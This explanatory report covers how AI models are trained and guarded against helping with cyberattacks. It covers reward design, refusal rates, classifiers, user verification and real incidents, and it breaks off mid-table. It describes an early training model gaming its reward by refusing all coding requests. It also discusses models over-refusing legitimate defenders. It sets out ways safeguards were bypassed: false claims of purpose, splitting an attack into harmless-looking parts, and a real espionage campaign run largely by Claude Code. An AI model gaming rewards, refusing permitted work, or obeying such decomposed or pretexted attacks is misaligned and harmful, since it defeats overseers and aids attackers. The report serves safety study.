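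The checks gave an answer a score of 1 if it passed and 0 if it failed, and answers also had to follow the required format. At first, the model learned to refuse programming requests, because an answer with no code contains no vulnerabilities and so always counted as secure. The team then changed the scoring on secure-coding tasks so that only answers with secure code earned the full reward. A refusal without code earned 0.8, because some of these requests warranted refusal and a refusal is better than vulnerable code.

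The effect of the 0.8 depends on how good the model's other answers are. The training procedure, called GRPO, compares each answer with others that the model wrote to the same request:

advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable. Suppose a model writes one secure program, one refusal and two vulnerable programs, with rewards of 1, 0.8, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.45 and the refusal's advantage is about +0.77, so training encourages it. Later in training, the model might write three secure programs and one refusal. The refusal's reward is still 0.8, but the mean is now 0.95 and its advantage is about −1.7. Training then makes the model less likely to refuse a request that it has learned to fulfil safely.

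If all the answers to a request earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. The team therefore estimated what share of requests would produce answers with different rewards, and drew enough extra requests to make up for the rest. This made each training step 12% faster than with an established method that repeatedly draws new requests and discards the surplus.

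### The training data

For secure coding, the team began with almost 92,000 pieces of code from vulnerability records, research datasets and a model asked to write code that broke particular rules. CodeGuru confirmed vulnerabilities in 7,288 of them, covering 90 standard categories of weakness. Another model turned these into 69,000 requests that might lead a coding assistant to reproduce the vulnerabilities. Some requests asked directly for the insecure method, and others supplied a harmless beginning that was easy to continue insecurely.

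The requests for help with attacks came from real conversations, expert-written tests and synthetic examples, about 24,000 in all. The team also disguised some requests of both kinds with known jailbreak methods. This is how many requests of each type the 32-billion-parameter model trained on:

| Type of request | Rule learning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Writing secure code | 12,000 | 78,000 |
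| Declining to assist attacks | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Ordinary programming | 8,000 | 46,000 |
| Basic security questions | 4,000 | 11,000 |

Requests for help with attacks made up a quarter of the first stage but less than 6% of the second. The team left out requests that the model already handled correctly more than 70% of the time, because the model had little left to learn from them.

### Secure code improved more than refusals did

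The team tested the 14-billion-parameter model before training and after each stage. All the figures are percentages, and higher is better.

| Test | Starting model | After rule learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLMSec: secure code | 39.6 | 54.7 | 98.4 |
| CyberSecEval: secure code | 64.9 | 68.2 | 76.6 |
| CWEval: code both secure and working | 48.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| Red-team conversations: secure code | 47.9 | 59.1 | 79.3 |
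| Red-team conversations: no help with attacks | 96.1 | 98.2 | 96.8 |
| CyberSecEval MITRE: no help with attacks | 99.1 | 99.1 | 96.2 |

PurpCode's gain on CodeLMSec is impressive, and the test uses a different analysis program from the one that set the training rewards, so the model did not simply learn to satisfy the test's own checker. However, CodeLMSec checks only whether code is secure, not whether it works. CWEval checks both, and PurpCode's score on it rose by only four points. Every CWEval score in the paper is a multiple of 4, which suggests about 25 tasks, so the whole gain may be a single task. SafeCoder, an older training method tested for comparison, scored 97.9% on CodeLMSec but 20.0% on CWEval, which shows how much results on the two tests can differ. SafeCoder also answered only about a quarter of one set of harmless requests. PurpCode answered 97.9% of the same set, so its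 security gains can't have come mainly from refusing.

The red-team conversations allow the cleanest comparison between secure coding and refusing, because Liu and colleagues graded answers to the same 1,000 conversations for both. University teams in an Amazon competition had written the conversations to defeat an earlier PurpCode model. The share of answers with secure code rose by 31 percentage points. The share that gave no help with attacks rose from 96.1% to 98.2% after rule learning, then fell to 96.8% by the end of training, a net gain of 0.7 points.

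On the MITRE test, which has 1,000 requests for help with attacks, the number of unsafe answers rose from 9 to 38. Liu and colleagues attribute this drop in safety to randomness, because the starting model's answers were already close to 100% safe, and report slight improvements in the larger model. A difference of 29 answers is too large to be explained by which requests happened to be in the test, but results can also vary between training runs. A second run, which started from the same rule-learning model but used the older way of drawing requests, scored 99.2% on MITRE but 93.5% on the red-team conversations. Because the results moved in opposite directions, the experiment is not good evidence that reinforcement learning made refusals better or worse.

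It also had little room to show an improvement. Every model's instructions included a general safety policy, which may account for some of the starting model's high scores. Qwen3 models, whose developers had not documented any safety training, scored about 98% on MITRE under the same conditions. To find out what refusal training adds, researchers would need requests that the starting model often gets wrong, such as disguised ones. Among disguised requests, PurpCode did worst on those that escalated over several turns, a kind that its reinforcement learning had left out.

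A coding assistant can become better at writing secure code and, at the same time, more willing to help with cyberattacks. ProSec, another method in the comparison, raised the score for secure code on CyberSecEval from 64.9% to 75.5%, but the share of safe answers on the MITRE test fell from 99.1% to 82.5%.

### What current models refuse

PurpCode is small and dates from 2025. Anthropic's system cards have the most useful figures for recent commercial models, because they include a test of the model's own refusals with the separate safety classifiers switched off.

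The test uses Claude Code, a coding agent, which is a program that lets the model edit files and run commands on a computer. Anthropic gives the model 61 malicious requests, such as ones for help with malware or with flooding a website with traffic. It also gives 61 requests that the model should fulfil, such as analysing the results of a penetration test. Each request runs ten times. The card for Opus 5 gives these results:

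| Model | Malicious requests refused | Dual-use and benign requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.00% | 99.82% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.42% | 99.82% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.25% | 99.64% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.37% | 91.55% |

Opus 5 failed to refuse about one malicious attempt in nine. The card gives no breakdown by request, so the model could have failed occasionally on many requests or every time on a few. With 61 requests, small differences between the models mean little. The gap between Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 on malicious requests corresponds to only about two requests.

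The difference in the other column is larger, equivalent to about five requests. Sonnet 5 refuses slightly more malicious requests and fails noticeably more legitimate ones, much as the example with different weights on safety would predict. In Sonnet 5's card, Anthropic reports the same trade-off relative to its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, with Sonnet 5 refusing malicious requests much more reliably but also over-refusing more often. Anthropic reports the opposite pattern for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, which had the highest rate of helping with legitimate security tasks and the lowest rate of refusing malicious ones among the models evaluated.

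OpenAI's 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra is not comparable with Anthropic's similar result, because OpenAI's requests are attempts to get around refusals, while many of Anthropic's are openly malicious.

### Refusals and blocks

A user whose request is turned down often can't tell whether the model refused it or a separate system blocked it. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic describes one such system. A small detector, called a probe, monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation. When the probe flags an exchange, a second language model helps decide whether to block it. Anthropic measured the refusal rates in the table without this system.

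The Fable and Mythos models share the same weights. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), only Fable has the strong cyber safeguards that let the company offer it to everyone. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable's classifiers block penetration testing and exploit generation. When they block a cyber request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead.

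The classifiers block far more requests than the model itself refuses. In the Claude Code test, Mythos 5 fulfilled almost all the dual-use requests, including ones to test websites for vulnerabilities. Training makes the model refuse plainly abusive requests, and the classifiers restrict much of the remaining dual-use work for users Anthropic hasn't vetted.

The blocks are also easier to adjust, because a developer can loosen a classifier without retraining the main model. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says Anthropic set Fable 5's safeguards cautiously to release it quickly, and that they took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. With Fable 5.2, in November, early testing showed about 60% fewer cyber blocks than with Fable 5.1. Help Net Security reports Anthropic's claim that the newer safeguards are just as robust. Some of the change in what users experience therefore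 has nothing to do with how the model learned to refuse.

### Why the ability remains

The training objective does not reward the model for forgetting how to write exploits. The reward depends on the model's answer, so a refusal earns the same score whether or not the model could have written the exploit. The penalty for drift also discourages other changes to the model. Training it to explain and repair flaws may even help preserve the knowledge.

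The formula for the ideal result leads to the same conclusion, because it multiplies each answer's old probability by a positive number. An answer that was possible before training can therefore become rare but never impossible. In the example with a weight of 0.9, the exploit still appears 0.15% of the time, so someone who asked 1,000 times would have about a 77% chance of getting it at least once. Real training only approximates the formula, but it also works by changing how often the model gives answers it could already produce.

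Developers test helpful-only models to measure abilities that refusals might otherwise hide. Anthropic tested whether Opus 5 could run covert influence campaigns by managing fake accounts on simulated social media. A helpful-only version, with reduced safety training, scored 23.5 and 26 out of 32 in the two scenarios, while the fully trained version refused to take part.

This comparison is limited as evidence about refusal training because the helpful-only model is a different version. It shows that the ability was present without the full safety training, but not that the ability survived that training. The card's hacking tests come closer to showing that it survived. They ran without the production safeguards and, according to the card, tests use the finished model unless otherwise stated. If that holds here, the Opus 5 that refused 89% of malicious requests in Claude Code also wrote full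 Firefox exploits in 52.4% of its attempts. The model presumably treated the test as legitimate work, as it would a request from an attacker with a convincing enough story.

### When ability grows faster than refusal

Reinforcement learning can also make a model more capable of the attacks that refusals are meant to prevent. PurpCode's second stage included 46,000 ordinary programming requests so that safety training would not make the model worse at programming. The effect on programming was small and mixed, with one standard score rising from 79.9% to 82.4% and another falling from 68.5% to 66.4%. Commercial developers train on far more programming tasks, to improve the skill and not just preserve it. General improvements probably produced most of Opus 5's hacking ability.

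A steady refusal rate can therefore hide a growing risk. An attacker's request succeeds only if the model agrees to help and then manages the task:

chance of success = (1 − refusal rate) · (success rate when the model tries)

Combining the refusal rates from Claude Code with the success rates from the Firefox test gives a rough illustration. The two tests use different requests, so the products are not estimates of real risk.

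- Opus 4.8: 10.6% · 8.8% ≈ 0.9%
- Opus 5: 11.0% · 52.4% ≈ 5.8%

Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 refuse malicious requests at almost the same rate, but the chance of success is about six times as high for Opus 5. Opus 5 would have to refuse about 98% of the malicious requests to lower that chance to the level of Opus 4.8.

Opus 5.5 moved further in this direction. Anthropic reports that it equalled or outperformed both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in its system card, but refused malicious requests in Claude Code the least often of the three. Anthropic compensated outside the model by temporarily giving the classifiers a wider safety margin against jailbreaks, and accepted more false alarms while it worked on making the classifiers more precise.

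## Telling attack from defence

The false alarms that Anthropic accepted with Opus 5.5 affect people who defend computers. Suppose an analyst finds an unfamiliar program on a company server and asks a model how the program restarts after every reboot. Someone writing malware might ask an identical question, and the correct answer is the same for both.

A model can rarely tell whether an attacker or a defender is asking. It sees the conversation and any files that come with it, but it can't call the user's employer or check who owns a server. A coding agent on a company's computer sees more, such as internal documents, but someone who has broken into that computer could show it the same documents.

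### When refusing is the better choice

Suppose that answering a legitimate user is worth B, that helping an attacker costs H, and that refusing is worth nothing either way. If p is the chance that a request is malicious, the average value of answering is:

(1 − p) · B − p · H

Refusing is better when p is greater than B / (B + H). With B = 1 and H = 9, the threshold is 10%.

If 1,000 requests each have a 12% chance of being malicious, about 880 come from legitimate users and 120 from attackers. Answering them all would produce 880 units of benefit and 1,080 of harm, so the developer should refuse them, even though more than seven legitimate users are refused for every attacker. The rule can therefore be right even when most of the people refused are legitimate users.

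The threshold depends heavily on H, which should include only the harm that the answer adds. If an attacker could get equally good help from another model, H might be 1 instead of 9, and the threshold would rise to 50%.

A partial answer can be better than refusing or answering in full. Suppose that explaining a flaw without giving an exploit provides 0.6 units of benefit to a legitimate user and does 1 unit of harm when the user is an attacker. At a 12% chance that the user is an attacker, the partial answer has an average value of about +0.41, compared with 0 for refusing and −0.2 for answering in full. Refusing is the best choice only when that chance exceeds 37.5%.

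All these values are invented, and a developer can't look up the real ones. Most of the available evidence is about how often models refuse legitimate users.

### Refusals in a defence competition

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which US student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. The organisers had approved the exercise, so the researchers could treat every request as legitimate. Each conversation had one request and one answer.

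The models refused 12.2% of the requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 6.6%. The models most often refused requests to harden systems (43.8%) and analyse malware (34.3%), and they refused no requests to analyse logs.

The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained at least one of 11 words associated with attacks, such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. The two groups were different requests, though the paper calls them semantically equivalent, and those with attack words may also have asked for riskier things. The published percentages imply that only about 120 requests contained an attack word and that about seven in eight refusals were of requests without one, so these words can't explain most of the refusals. The researchers could predict refusals much better from a numerical summary of a request's overall meaning than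 from attack words and claims of authorisation, which suggests that the models were reacting to a general resemblance to harmful requests.

Saying that the work was authorised seemed to make refusals more likely. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned something like a defending team, a competition or permission, and 11.6% of the others. Among requests containing attack words, they refused 50.0% of those with such a mention and 28.7% of those without. The 50.0% is weak evidence, because the percentages imply that it comes from only about ten requests.

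To test the effect more directly, Campbell and colleagues had the requests rewritten without the mention of authorisation, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence because the tasks stayed the same. However, the paper describes rewriting only requests that the models had refused. A model can answer the same request differently each time, so some of those requests might have succeeded if resubmitted unchanged.

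The researchers suspect that models have learned to associate claims of authorisation with attempts to trick them, and they regard this as a failure. But the suspicion could be justified. Suppose that 5% of all requests are malicious and that attackers claim authorisation three times as often as defenders do. Then 15 / (15 + 95), or about 14%, of the requests that claim authorisation would be malicious, which is above the 10% threshold in the earlier example. Only about one in 18 of the students' requests mentioned authorisation, so attackers would not have to lie very often for the claim to become a warning sign. The competition data contain no attackers, so it is unknown how often they do lie.

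The overall refusal rate is also uncertain. A program counted refusals by searching for set phrases, including "could be misused for", which can appear in a helpful answer. In a check of 200 answers, the program counted 50% as refusals and human readers counted 35%. The researchers conclude that their rates are upper bounds. But the program flagged a much larger share of this sample than of the full collection, and it also missed some refusals, so the true overall rate could be close to 12.2%.

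All three models date from 2024. Opus 5 fulfilled almost all the legitimate requests in Anthropic's Claude Code test, so a defender using a current Claude model may be more likely to be blocked by a classifier than refused by the model.

### Locked out during an attack

In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, which meant sending a model large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code. It first tried leading commercial models over the internet, but its requests were "blocked by the providers' safety guardrails". It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines, and finished in hours an analysis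 that would usually take days.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that defenders can't have tools "refusing to examine malicious payloads" or getting their accounts flagged during an incident (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*).

Neither account establishes whether a model or a classifier rejected the requests. "Blocked by guardrails" sounds more like a classifier, "refusing" could describe either, and flagging user accounts is done by a monitoring system. The remedy depends on which it was, because a provider can exempt a customer from a classifier more easily than from a refusal the model learned in training. Neither account names the providers, so outsiders can't check what happened.

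The incident became part of a political argument. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue. The threshold example supports him on tasks that an open-weight model does equally well, because a refusal then prevents little harm, but it supports him less when the restricted model can do something the open one can't. Delangue's company is built around open models, so he has an interest in the lesson he draws. Hugging Face was more cautious in its own statement, saying that the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models and advising defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident.

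### Judging the content of a request

One way to reduce such mistakes is to judge what the answer would do and ignore the user's stated purpose, which is a poor guide. In an example from *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026), three leading models refused a request to collect files of passwords from a company's cloud storage and erase the activity logs, but complied when the same instructions came with a different introduction.

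The researchers, most of them at Irregular, asked security experts to write and grade a range of requests while ignoring any stated intent. When two similar requests seemed to deserve different treatment, the team revised its definitions to separate them. This process produced five properties, each with four or five grades.

The table applies them to two requests from the paper. Both users want instructions for making a program start automatically, one on a particular brand of network device and the other on a Windows computer.

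| Property | What it measures | Network device | Windows computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the answer would carry out | Meaningful | Meaningful |
| Offensive risk | How much harm the attack could do | Medium | Low |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer supplies | Expert | Apprentice |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security | Negligible | Negligible |
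| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users make such requests | Quite uncommon | Quite common |

Standard catalogues of attack methods put both requests in the same category, because attackers use automatic start-up to keep access to a machine. The framework separates them. Many ordinary Windows programs start automatically, and antivirus software is likely to notice a malicious one. Honest users have less reason to make a program start automatically on the network device, and defenders are less likely to detect a malicious one there.

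The properties correspond roughly to the quantities in the threshold example. Contribution, risk and complexity help estimate the harm H, and defensive benefit helps estimate the value B. Complexity also raises B, because an expert answer is more valuable to a defender who lacks the expertise. Frequency is weak evidence about p, because a request that honest users almost never make is more likely to come from an attacker.

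A developer must still decide which combinations of grades to allow. The strictest policy in the paper permits only requests with low risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. Under the grades in the table, it would refuse both requests, including the one that Windows administrators often make. A policy that also considered frequency could allow the Windows request. The grades are also open to dispute. The paper describes the Windows request's defensive relevance as meaningful in its discussion but grades the defensive benefit as negligible in its table.

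Linder and colleagues present the framework as a summary of expert judgement and don't test whether it stops more attackers or helps more defenders than existing policies. They also don't specify how a program would assign the grades. Because the framework grades one request at a time, an attacker could divide a harmful task into parts that each receive a low grade.

Ignoring stated intent altogether also discards useful evidence. Although attackers can easily claim a good purpose, a stated malicious purpose is informative because defenders have little reason to claim one. Anthropic therefore prohibits any request with stated malicious intent, even from the most thoroughly vetted users.

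### Drawing the line by task

A developer can also sort requests into broad kinds of work and block the kinds that attackers do more than defenders do. For example, Anthropic's classifiers on Opus 5 allow any user to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the text that programmers write, but not in compiled programs, which consist of instructions for the processor.

Anthropic reasons that people who build software need to find the flaws in their own source code, whereas attackers often have only the compiled program. The division is imperfect. Attackers can download the source code of open-source software, and defenders often have to examine compiled programs, because malware usually reaches them in that form and companies rarely get the source code of the software they buy.

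Still, allowing one more kind of task can make a large difference to ordinary users. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic expected Opus 5's classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. According to the system card, the only change in what the classifiers block is that they now allow searching source code for flaws. If that accounts for the whole reduction, most of Fable 5's interventions affected people doing such searches.

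### How the classifiers enforce the line

The probe in Anthropic's two-stage system reads the model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes text. In its simplest form, a probe adds these numbers up with different weights:

score = w₁ · a₁ + w₂ · a₂ + … + b

Each a is one activation. The developer sets the weights w and the constant b by training the probe on examples of harmful and harmless exchanges. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little work and can screen all traffic. The language model that checks the flagged exchanges takes more computation but can examine each one in more detail.

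Anthropic trained the classifiers on cyber exchanges that broke its rules, and added versions that imitated the jailbreaks it was most concerned about. It then had automated attackers look for weaknesses and added their attempts to the training data. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, because these can enable widespread abuse.

Using two stages helps, but false alarms remain, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 exchanges are harmful. The probe flags 99 of them, along with 2% of the harmless ones, or 1,998. The second classifier therefore examines 2,097 exchanges instead of 100,000. If it confirms 95 of the harmful exchanges and wrongly confirms 5% of the harmless ones the probe flagged, the system blocks 95 harmful exchanges and about 100 harmless ones. More than half of the blocks would be mistakes, even though both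 stages are fairly accurate, because harmful exchanges are rare.

Anthropic intends its classifiers to block some dual-use work whatever its purpose, so many blocks of legitimate work are not classifier errors. More accurate detection would not help a penetration tester blocked for this reason, but proof of identity might.

### Verifying the user

Anthropic's three-tier Cyber Verification Program, which the company expanded in October 2026, gives approved users access to Mythos models and fewer blocks on Opus and Sonnet models.

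| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

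Individuals prove their identity with a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation that wants Red Team Access must also show evidence of its work, such as a testing accreditation, and confirm that it runs background checks and controls the devices its testers use. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government. Some acts, including extortion and mass destruction of data, remain prohibited in every tier.

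In the threshold example, verification lowers p, the share of requests that are malicious. If 12% of the public's requests for some task were malicious but only 1% of verified users' requests were, the average value of having the same model answer the same request would rise from −0.2 for the public to +0.9 for verified users.

Anthropic tested the tiers by giving Opus 5.5 ten challenges from CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of complete attack operations, with five attempts at each. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* reports the results:

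| Access | Attempts that met a block | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No verified access | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

The classifiers made a large difference to what the same model could accomplish. Some attack operations can still succeed under Defense Access, though four successes out of 50 are too few to give a precise rate. The test doesn't measure how well this tier serves its intended users, because it contains only attacks. To measure that, Anthropic would need to run a similar set of defensive tasks, such as analysing malware, and count the blocks. The company warns that approved users may still meet refusals and blocks on work that their tier allows.

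Verification also has gaps, because an approved employee could misuse the access or an attacker could steal the account. Anthropic therefore requires strong login protection and normally keeps users' data to look for misuse. Keeping this data can be a problem for a company with confidential information. Hugging Face, for example, was glad that its own analysis kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside its systems.

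The process also favours people who apply in advance, because even a two-day wait is long during an attack. Independent researchers can't get Red Team Access at all, however skilled they are.

### Changing the classifier or the model

OpenAI announced in December 2025 that it would introduce tiered access, and it now runs a similar programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares three levels of access. In its example, a user asks for a working demonstration of an exploit for a published vulnerability. With ordinary access, either a classifier flags the chat or GPT-5.5 declines and offers safer help, such as a program that checks for affected versions. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 writes the demonstration for a test environment but declines to try it on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered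 to a smaller group of defenders, also prepares the test on the live website.

Anthropic and OpenAI reach their most permissive level differently. Anthropic describes its tiers as adjustments to its safeguards. OpenAI's classifiers also block less for approved users, but OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber separately to be more permissive. It says this first version was not meant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, so the extra training mainly made the model more willing to comply with requests.

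Neither programme fully solves authorisation, because checking a tester's identity does not show that the tester has permission to attack a particular website. Anthropic asks some organisations to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but the model can't check this when a request arrives. OpenAI says that broader access will require more confidence about who is using a model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised.

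Classifiers run alongside the model, so a developer can apply different rules to each account even when users share the same weights. The developer can also withdraw an approval without retraining. Refusals learned in training are harder to vary between users, which is why OpenAI needed a separately trained version of its model.

Data filtering is even less flexible, because approving a penetration tester's account would not restore knowledge of exploits that the developer had filtered out of the pretraining data. The developer would have to supply the missing documents with each request, train a second model or build the knowledge into a removable module, as Roland and colleagues did with academic security papers. This is a strong reason to keep the knowledge in a hosted model and control who can use it, but it does not apply to open-weight models, which anyone can run without an account.

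## How refusals fail against users of hosted models

An attacker who can only send requests to a hosted model can get around its refusal training by lying about the purpose of the work, dividing a harmful project into harmless-looking parts, or writing requests unlike those the developer trained it on.

### A false account of purpose

Refusal training fails when the text of a request doesn't show whether answering it would do harm. A thief can copy a penetration tester's explanation for a request, so a developer who rewards the model for helping the tester also rewards it for helping the thief. More training of the same kind can't fix this, because the text doesn't contain the information needed to tell the two apart.

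Anthropic's policy experts saw a related weakness when they read through Claude Opus 5's test conversations. Failures in several subjects were concentrated in requests presented as a mock-up, fiction or role-play, according to the system card. The review covered many kinds of harm, so it doesn't show how often this happens with hacking.

### A harmful project in harmless parts

Training that scores one answer at a time also depends on a harmful project containing at least one request that looks harmful. Many attacks consist largely of routine administrative tasks, such as listing the machines on a network or summarising a database.

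Suppose a model refuses requests for a complete attack plan 90% of the time, but refuses each of the plan's ten parts only 2% of the time when asked for them separately (these numbers are invented). The chance of getting all ten answers is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, compared with 10% for the complete plan. The user still has to divide the plan sensibly, which takes some skill or the help of another model.

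A model can resist a harmful task that a user has split into smaller requests by considering the whole conversation. In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic describes a test in which a simulated user asked for the components of a covert influence campaign one at a time. Mythos 5 declined the later requests because of what the earlier ones had already produced. But if the parts arrive in separate conversations, only the provider, which handles all the traffic, has a chance of connecting them.

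### Requests unlike the training examples

Reinforcement learning raises a model's average score over a collection of requests. A high average doesn't guarantee that what the model learns will carry over to other requests, though the developer assumes it will. Attackers look for exceptions, such as the disguised, escalating requests that PurpCode handled worst.

Developers can add each newly discovered trick to the training data, which helps against that trick and close variants. Tests of Fable 5 illustrate the value and limit of this approach, although they measured its training and classifiers together. An outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Anthropic reports that Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's harmful single requests. But AISI's testers developed their own jailbreak and within a few hours got answers about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

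### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation by a group it calls GTG-1002 and describes as sponsored by the Chinese state. According to its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

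The group built software that connected Claude Code to standard security-testing tools. After a person chose a target, the model mapped its systems, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote and tested exploits, collected passwords, moved between machines and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. People approved the main decisions, such as when to start exploiting a flaw and which data to take. In one example, the model spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a vulnerability, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result.

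The campaign's operators falsely claimed to work for legitimate security firms doing defensive tests. Their software also split the project into small technical tasks for Claude, each of which looked legitimate on its own.

Anthropic eventually detected the group because of its sustained activity. At its peak the operation made thousands of requests, at a rate of several per second. Anthropic investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified victims and the authorities. It then improved its cyber classifiers and began work on systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

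Claude's errors also hindered the group. The model sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its claims. These errors came from the model's limited ability, not from a safeguard, and attackers can expect fewer of them as models improve.

When the report came out, some security researchers objected that it contained none of the technical traces, such as network addresses or file fingerprints, that other defenders could use to look for the same attackers or check the story. They also questioned how much of the attack was new, since the tools were standard and few intrusions succeeded, and whether the model had been as autonomous as Anthropic claimed. The doubts about autonomy are reasonable, because Anthropic inferred the 80 to 90% figure from the speed, volume and pattern of requests and doesn't explain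 how it divided the work into units. Anthropic also sells AI to defenders and encourages them in the report to use more of it. But these objections do little to weaken the evidence about refusals, because Anthropic had no obvious reason to invent a failure of its own safeguards.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it three days later. The US government had ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

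The US government's order to suspend access to Fable 5 followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past the model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes the technique as essentially a request for ordinary code repair.

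Anthropic argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. It repeated the work with less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and they found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. This is a good argument that the bypass did little harm, but a weaker defence of the safeguards, which were supposed to block the request. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so the account of what the bypass achieved comes from Anthropic, whose product was at stake.

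Refusal training had little to do with this failure. Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, fulfilled almost all the dual-use requests in Anthropic's Claude Code test, so a model that looks for flaws in code is probably behaving as its developers intended. The classifiers on Fable 5 should have intervened. Like refusals, they had difficulty when a user gave a false purpose, because finding a flaw to repair it looks much like finding one to exploit it.

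The remedy was therefore a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) gives the length of the suspension as 19 days.

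Within weeks, Anthropic let Opus 5 users search source code for vulnerabilities, which was much of what the bypass had made possible. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 also allows these searches. Fable 5 had blocked many of them as part of a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block to catch more of the harmful ones. A bypass that only gets requests in this band answered is much less serious than one that produces new exploits.

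To make that distinction explicit, Anthropic is drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft that Anthropic published rates a bypass from 0 to 4 by adding up scores for four properties:

- how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily an attacker could discover or obtain it

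If the first score is zero, the whole rating is zero. A bypass that led a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, would have been serious in December 2021, when the flaw was new, but would rate zero today because every scanner detects it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would also score at or near zero.

The scale measures the harm that one model adds, which is the right quantity for deciding whether that model should answer. However, this means that a bypass is rated as less serious whenever another company releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. A government worried about the total number of attacks might want a different measure.

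### How well current safeguards withstand testing

For the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic tested the protected model with an AI attacker, a helpful-only model instructed to imitate a human tester. The attacker could call Opus 5 up to 400 times, was told when a request was blocked, and could return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Each task had a concrete goal in an isolated environment, such as producing working ransomware or copying data out of a network. An automatic check determined whether the attacker had achieved the goal, so just describing an attack didn't count.

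Anthropic reports that the attacker's success rate against Opus 5 was very low, similar to the rate against Fable 5. In a comparable test for the Fable 5 card, the attacker completed 5% of the tasks against Fable 5, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 73% against Opus 4.7. All three models had their usual safeguards.

The 57% is striking because Opus 4.8 refused 89% of the malicious requests in the Claude Code test. The two tests use different tasks, and some of the AI attacker's tasks were simple and dual-use. Still, a model's refusal rate on fixed requests is a poor guide to how well it will withstand someone who keeps changing the request. Fable 5's stronger classifiers probably account for most of the fall from 57% to 5%, because Mythos 5 without classifiers refused about as many malicious requests as Opus 4.8 did.

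People outside Anthropic also attacked the safeguards. These are the main results from the two cards:

| Tester | Safeguards tested | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours | Answers to single harmful questions |
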